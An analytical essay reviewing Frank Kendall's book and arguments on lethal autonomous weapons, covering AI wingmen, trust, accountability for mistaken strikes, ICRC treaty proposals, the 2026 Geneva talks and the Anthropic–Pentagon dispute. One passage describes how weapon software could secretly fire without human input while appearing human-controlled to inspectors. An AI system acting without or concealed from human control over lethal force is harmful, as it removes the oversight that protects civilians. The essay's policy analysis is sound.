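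Kendall's rifle-range example also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Soldiers on the range decide whether to shoot at pop-up targets, and he finds it easy to imagine an AI doing this perfectly. That is plausible, because the range staff know which targets are hostile and can score every shot. In war, investigators may take months to establish whether a dead person was a combatant, and sometimes they never find out. It is hard to show that an AI decides better than a person when nobody can reliably tell which decisions were right.

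Kendall's traffic-stop example is a better argument, but it supports rule-based machines rather than ones like the X-62A. He said that many Americans would rather have a robot than a police officer stop them, because people can program a robot never to shoot, or to shoot only if a certain event occurs. Such a robot is appealing because a human has made the decision in advance and the robot cannot panic. Daniela Rus, a computer scientist at MIT, distinguishes rule-based systems from machine learning, which is most useful where clear rules are hard to write. The X-62A used machine learning for that reason. Valpiani warned that such software is "not fully understandable", and in 2024 no civil or military procedure existed for certifying it for flight-critical systems.

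Kendall's test addresses the objection that machines will make more mistakes than humans. The UN and the Red Cross have appealed for human control of life-and-death decisions regardless of how well the machine performs. More flight data therefore will not refute their principle, though one can reject it on other grounds.

### What pilots and officials say about trust

Pilots have a strong reason to want the drones to work. Kendall once asked a crew developing tactics for the drones why there was so little resistance to them, and a young fighter pilot replied, "Sir, these things are going to save our lives."

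The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which is trying out the drones, teaches their mission software as it would a student pilot. The software has to hold position and avoid traffic before it moves on to tactics, according to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*. The Air Force keeps this software separate from the code that keeps the aircraft flying safely, so it can update or replace the mission software quickly. That is good engineering, but pilots who have learned to trust one version may have to rebuild that trust with the next.

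By September 2026 the defence press was treating trust as a problem the Air Force still had to solve. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. Experts in *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) also worried about fast, reckless enemy AI that might operate with less oversight.

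The Pentagon has no agreed definition of trust. An essay in War on the Rocks predicts that lawyers and compliance officials would define it as being able to explain the AI's decisions and keep a human in the loop. The essay argues that this definition would make it easier to assign blame but would not help win wars. Kendall's definition is closer to the essay's position, since he mainly asks whether the machine does the job better.

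Search, who has since flight-tested Collaborative Combat Aircraft, gives the most detailed account of the problem. He writes that he went from being a pilot to "something like a dog handler" in a single keystroke. Pilots normally treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but an AI wingman may do something unexpected and correct, such as distracting an enemy to save the fighter pilot's life. It might also cause a collision with a friendly aircraft. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) found that no existing guidance teaches operators to tell whether a surprising machine is "smart or broken".

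This complicates Kendall's first step, in which engineers verify that the AI does exactly what they designed it to do. If much of the AI's value lies in unplanned moves, checking it against a specification will not show whether those moves are good. Search wants manuals that estimate the risk of each task as a probability, account for how much attention the operator can spare, and define what operators are responsible for when conditions change. Without such guidance, he writes, operators will have "no reason to trust these systems" or take responsibility for what the systems do.

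## Why Kendall prefers accountability to a ban on autonomous weapons

Kendall wants someone to be legally accountable for what autonomous drones do. "You don't enforce laws against machines; you enforce them against people," he said at the Reagan forum in December 2023, according to Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says*. He also said there that a force with a human in the loop would lose. He wanted a way to hold people accountable for what AI does, not to "somehow limit what we can do with AI".

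Kendall named two lethal mistakes an AI could make: failing to attack a target it should have attacked, and attacking civilians or friendly forces. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack on civilians can be a crime, but a drone's failure to fire breaks no law, even if a pilot dies as a result. Whoever sets the level of certainty required before the drone fires makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely.

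US policy does not say where to strike that balance. Kendall acknowledged this "gray space" to Breaking Defense in July 2024, while promising to keep meaningful human control. He thought the military knew the rules of war and how to build them into its systems, but he was troubled by the question of whom to blame when a weapon broke them. It could be the user, the designer, the tester or "somebody in the chain of command". He called for a discussion but did not give an answer. In his book two years later, he wrote that all of them should be held responsible.

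*Lethal Autonomy: The Future of Warfare Whether We Like It or Not* came out in July 2026, when Kendall was a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a progressive Washington think tank. The book covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace in turn, according to the center's launch event announcement, *Lethal Autonomy*.

Joseph Chapa wrote in The Dispatch that if anyone is qualified to tell the Pentagon how to adjust, it is Kendall, though he also warned that the unintended errors of statistical AI could have grave consequences in war. Post Hill Press quotes the passage to promote the book, and publishers tend to choose favourable passages. Post Hill Press' *Lethal Autonomy* also carries the opening of a more doubtful review, "Are We Asking the Right Questions?", which calls the book thoughtful but argues that whether a technology works matters less than whether the military has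 asked the right strategic questions before reorganising around it.

### Where would a ban draw the line?

In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from the book, Kendall says he is "all for effective arms control" if it is enforceable. He doubts that a ban on autonomous weapons could be enforced, first because it is hard to define what to ban. He argues that a treaty could not allow defensive weapons and forbid offensive ones, because an automatic air defence system can shoot down an airliner. He also sees no obvious cut-off in the degree of autonomy, because armies want software that detects targets, infers what an enemy intends and plans the attack, and these abilities all improve gradually.

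Kendall also considers a ban on arming any uncrewed vehicle. It would outlaw cruise missiles, which no major power would accept, and it would not cover crewed aircraft and ships that can fire on their own.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn agree that autonomy is a spectrum. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they complain that people use the same words for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides whom to kill and when. They still want rules, but would have lawmakers ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also finds no agreement on the term and thinks updating the definitions would be enough.

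The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoids much of Kendall's difficulty because it does not propose to ban all autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) supports a treaty with two tiers:

- It would prohibit weapons that are unpredictable and weapons that target people directly.
- It would restrict the rest, with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

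Under such a treaty, an air defence battery that shoots at missiles would stay legal within limits. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft that hunts enemy fighters would probably also stay legal because it targets aircraft, even though the pilots inside them may die. A drone that hunts individual soldiers would be illegal. The Pentagon already makes a similar distinction in Directive 3000.09, which exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they target equipment and not people.

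Kendall's objection does apply to the other prohibited class, unpredictable weapons. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes these as weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force. No operator can predict it completely, so negotiators would have to decide how much uncertainty to allow.

### Could inspectors catch a cheat?

Kendall admits there is one sharp boundary, between preparing an attack and pulling the trigger. He gives it little weight because secretly crossing it would, he writes, be "simplicity itself". In a modern weapon the trigger is a switch, usually digital, and the person's decision often reaches it over a data link from far away. A country could automate everything else, leave the switch to a person while inspectors were watching, and include software that can close it without human input. To catch this,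 inspectors would need detailed designs and deep access to the weapons, and he thinks no nation would provide either.

This is the best part of his case against a ban. The ICRC replies with precedents, above all the protocol that prohibited blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. It has worked well without inspectors, but few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, whereas many want autonomy. The ICRC also points to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but those weapons are physical objects that people can find and count.

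A rule about how a weapon is used would be easier to police than a rule about what it can do. The law forbids shooting prisoners, and investigators can look for bodies and witnesses afterwards without having inspected armies in advance. They may also be able to find evidence of how drones were used. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said openly that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." A treaty would make people less open about such attacks, and a wrecked drone may not reveal whether a person approved its last one.

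### Should machines do the fighting?

Even if a ban could work, Kendall is not sure he would want one. People have handed many dull and painful jobs to machines, and he asks why war should be different. He recalls that his friend Bob Scales, a retired Army general, used to say that a basic job of infantrymen in counterinsurgency was to walk toward the enemy and draw fire. Kendall once gathered generals at the Pentagon to look for a way to end this. They made little progress, and he now thinks cheap, expendable machines could draw fire instead.

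The idea is humane, but a robot can draw fire without deciding whom to kill. It could be unarmed, or a soldier could control its gun remotely. The example supports uncrewed vehicles much more than lethal autonomy.

Kendall also leaves out the people on the other side when he describes machines fighting in our place. Two drones can fight each other without anyone dying, but a drone that fights infantry kills people, which is what the treaty's supporters most want to prevent. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned in a joint statement, quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, of "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". An ICRC expert told Jurist that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Someone who cares only about the number of deaths can reject this objection,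 but Kendall does not really answer it.

The ICRC also replies on practical grounds, pointing out that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning against promising clean wars, though it does not show how much of the devastation autonomy caused.

Finally, Kendall objects that nobody can stop the technology or slow it much, because most of it will advance for civilian reasons and some states will use it regardless of ethics. The ICRC agrees that autonomous weapons "are here – and spreading fast" and takes this as a reason to hurry.

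### Who would answer for a mistaken strike?

Instead of a ban, Kendall would give everyone involved with a weapon a legal duty to ensure that it complies with the law of armed conflict. He includes designers, testers, buyers, the people who field the weapon, military operators and political leaders. As the Air Force secretary who launched the CCA, he would have owed this duty himself. In some cases he would impose strict liability, which holds a person or organisation liable without proof of fault. He also suggests that a named official and organisation certify each weapon's compliance, much as regulators certify that an aircraft is safe to fly.

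Kendall also asks whether the law should set a stricter limit on civilian harm for machines than for people, with today's standard as the minimum. If it did, a strike that was lawful for a pilot could be unlawful for a drone. An AI that was only slightly better than a person would then pass his "let the AI do it" test but might still fall short of the legal standard.

An invented case shows how the scheme might work. A commander sends four drones to destroy mobile missile launchers in a 20 km by 20 km area over two hours, while a pilot supervises. One drone mistakes three water trucks for launchers and attacks them, killing nine civilians. The pilot has eight seconds to stop the attack. Such a mistake is plausible. Kendall told ChinaTalk that Iraq's mobile Scud missiles were hard to find in 1991 because "a truck's a truck".

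| Person | Possible fault | Where proof would be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Trained the software on too few pictures of civilian trucks | The company can say that nobody could foresee this particular error |
| Tester | Never tried the drone on water trucks | No tester can try everything |
| Certifying official | Signed despite a known weakness | The signature is easy to find, but the test results may be secret |
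| Commander | Chose a large area with a busy road | Someone must show that the commander knew, or should have known, about the traffic |
| Supervising pilot | Did not stop the attack | The display showed a launcher, and there were eight seconds to doubt it |
| Political leader | Approved the weapon for this kind of mission | The leader relied on everyone else |

Kendall's answer is convincing for a deliberate massacre, since those who ordered or permitted it are already responsible. The case of the water trucks is harder, because nine people died although nobody meant to kill civilians and each person involved may have acted reasonably. Criminal courts generally require proof of intent, or at least recklessness. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that Human Rights Watch has warned of such accountability gaps. Castellanos-Jankiewicz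 likewise wants rules that reach beyond individual intent, partly because many of these systems are black boxes whose decisions outsiders cannot trace.

Strict liability would close part of the gap, because the families would not have to show who was careless. However, it suits compensation better than prison, and US law now limits compensation claims. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime. The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* also protects many contractors whose equipment follows government specifications. Congress would have to change these rules before Kendall's scheme could help the drivers' families much. Kendall says that lawyers would have a lot to work out.

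The certifying official may be the most useful part of the plan, because having one keeps six people from blaming one another. The role also does some good before anyone is killed, since an official who may have to answer for signing has a reason to refuse. But it is hard to know what to certify, because in 2024 there was no procedure for certifying even flight-critical AI software, and judging targets is harder than flying.

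The secrecy that Kendall thinks would defeat a ban is also a problem for his own scheme. An investigator would need the drone's recordings, the version of the software it was running that day and the test results, all of which would be held by the military that carried out the strike. If that military were China's, no American court could make the drone's designers testify. Kendall concedes that states do not enforce the law of armed conflict consistently, and he has since become more worried about his own country. In November 2026, he warned in *What Should Accountability Look Like for the Department of Defense?* that failing to hold leaders accountable for abuses at the Trump administration's Pentagon would invite future officials to repeat them.

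The ICRC's restrictions could make Kendall's plan easier to carry out. Suppose a treaty limited this kind of search to 30 minutes. The commander's written order for a two-hour search would then itself be a violation, and a prosecutor would not need to understand the software. It is much easier to hold people accountable for breaking a specific rule, though Kendall treats accountability as the alternative to new prohibitions.

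### The UN talks in November 2026

Such rules are a long way off. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years, and the convention's Seventh Review Conference took place in Geneva in November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the text that an expert group adopted in September a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

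Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text lost wording over the last two days. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still included negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Under the final text, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

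The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere.

Kendall predicted that major powers would not accept a ban, and so far he has been right. But the talks failed because a few powerful states did not want binding rules, not for the reason he puts first. Horowitz and Kahn note that the expert group had agreed on how to characterise autonomous weapons, though not yet on a definition. According to Jurist, Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Kendall also thinks existing law provides most of the standards, though he would add the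 new duties and liability.

A treaty made elsewhere could go ahead without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country. It might still make autonomous attacks on people more embarrassing. Kendall wants arms control to be enforceable, so he would probably not think that was enough.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Four months before the book came out, Kendall seemed to say that the United States already had a ban of sorts. Anthropic had wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out completely autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply chain risk. Kendall told ChinaTalk that preventing both uses was good, "but there are already laws and policies that prohibit them".

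Kendall sympathised with the Pentagon about the contract. He said officials could not keep track of different limits in every agreement they signed, and that a company that expects its customer to misuse a product should not sell it. Under OpenAI's approach, the government would list things it agreed not to do, but the list would not be part of the contract. Kendall thought this was closer to a safety warning, though he cautioned that he had not read all the terms. But he called the designation "an abuse of power" meant to punish Anthropic for disagreeing.

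Taken literally, Kendall's claim about existing law is mostly wrong, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot. No treaty bans weapons that fire without such approval either, as the Geneva talks showed. The law of armed conflict does forbid indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine fires.

The claim is easier to defend if it means only that some human must be involved somewhere, since the directive does require human judgment. Horowitz and Kahn write that the dispute was partly over definitions, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the Pentagon meant different things by their terms for these weapons. But the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and in June 2026, three months after the interview, Trump ordered it to do so. A contract would have given Anthropic a promise that the Pentagon could not change by itself.

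The claim also fits badly with the book, where Kendall says he does not know how to draw a line between permitted and forbidden weapons. If American law and policy already prohibit completely autonomous killing, someone has drawn that line. Kendall could reply that a country can impose a rule on itself without verifying that its rivals obey it. That is a good reply, but it means his argument about cheating is no reason for the United States to go without such a rule at home.

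Kendall told ChinaTalk that Congress should start regulating AI, perhaps through a new agency, because it was wrong either to do nothing or to bargain with individual companies. In October 2026, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from his colleagues at the Center for American Progress, went further and urged lawmakers to write "robust guardrails" for military AI into the annual defence bill.
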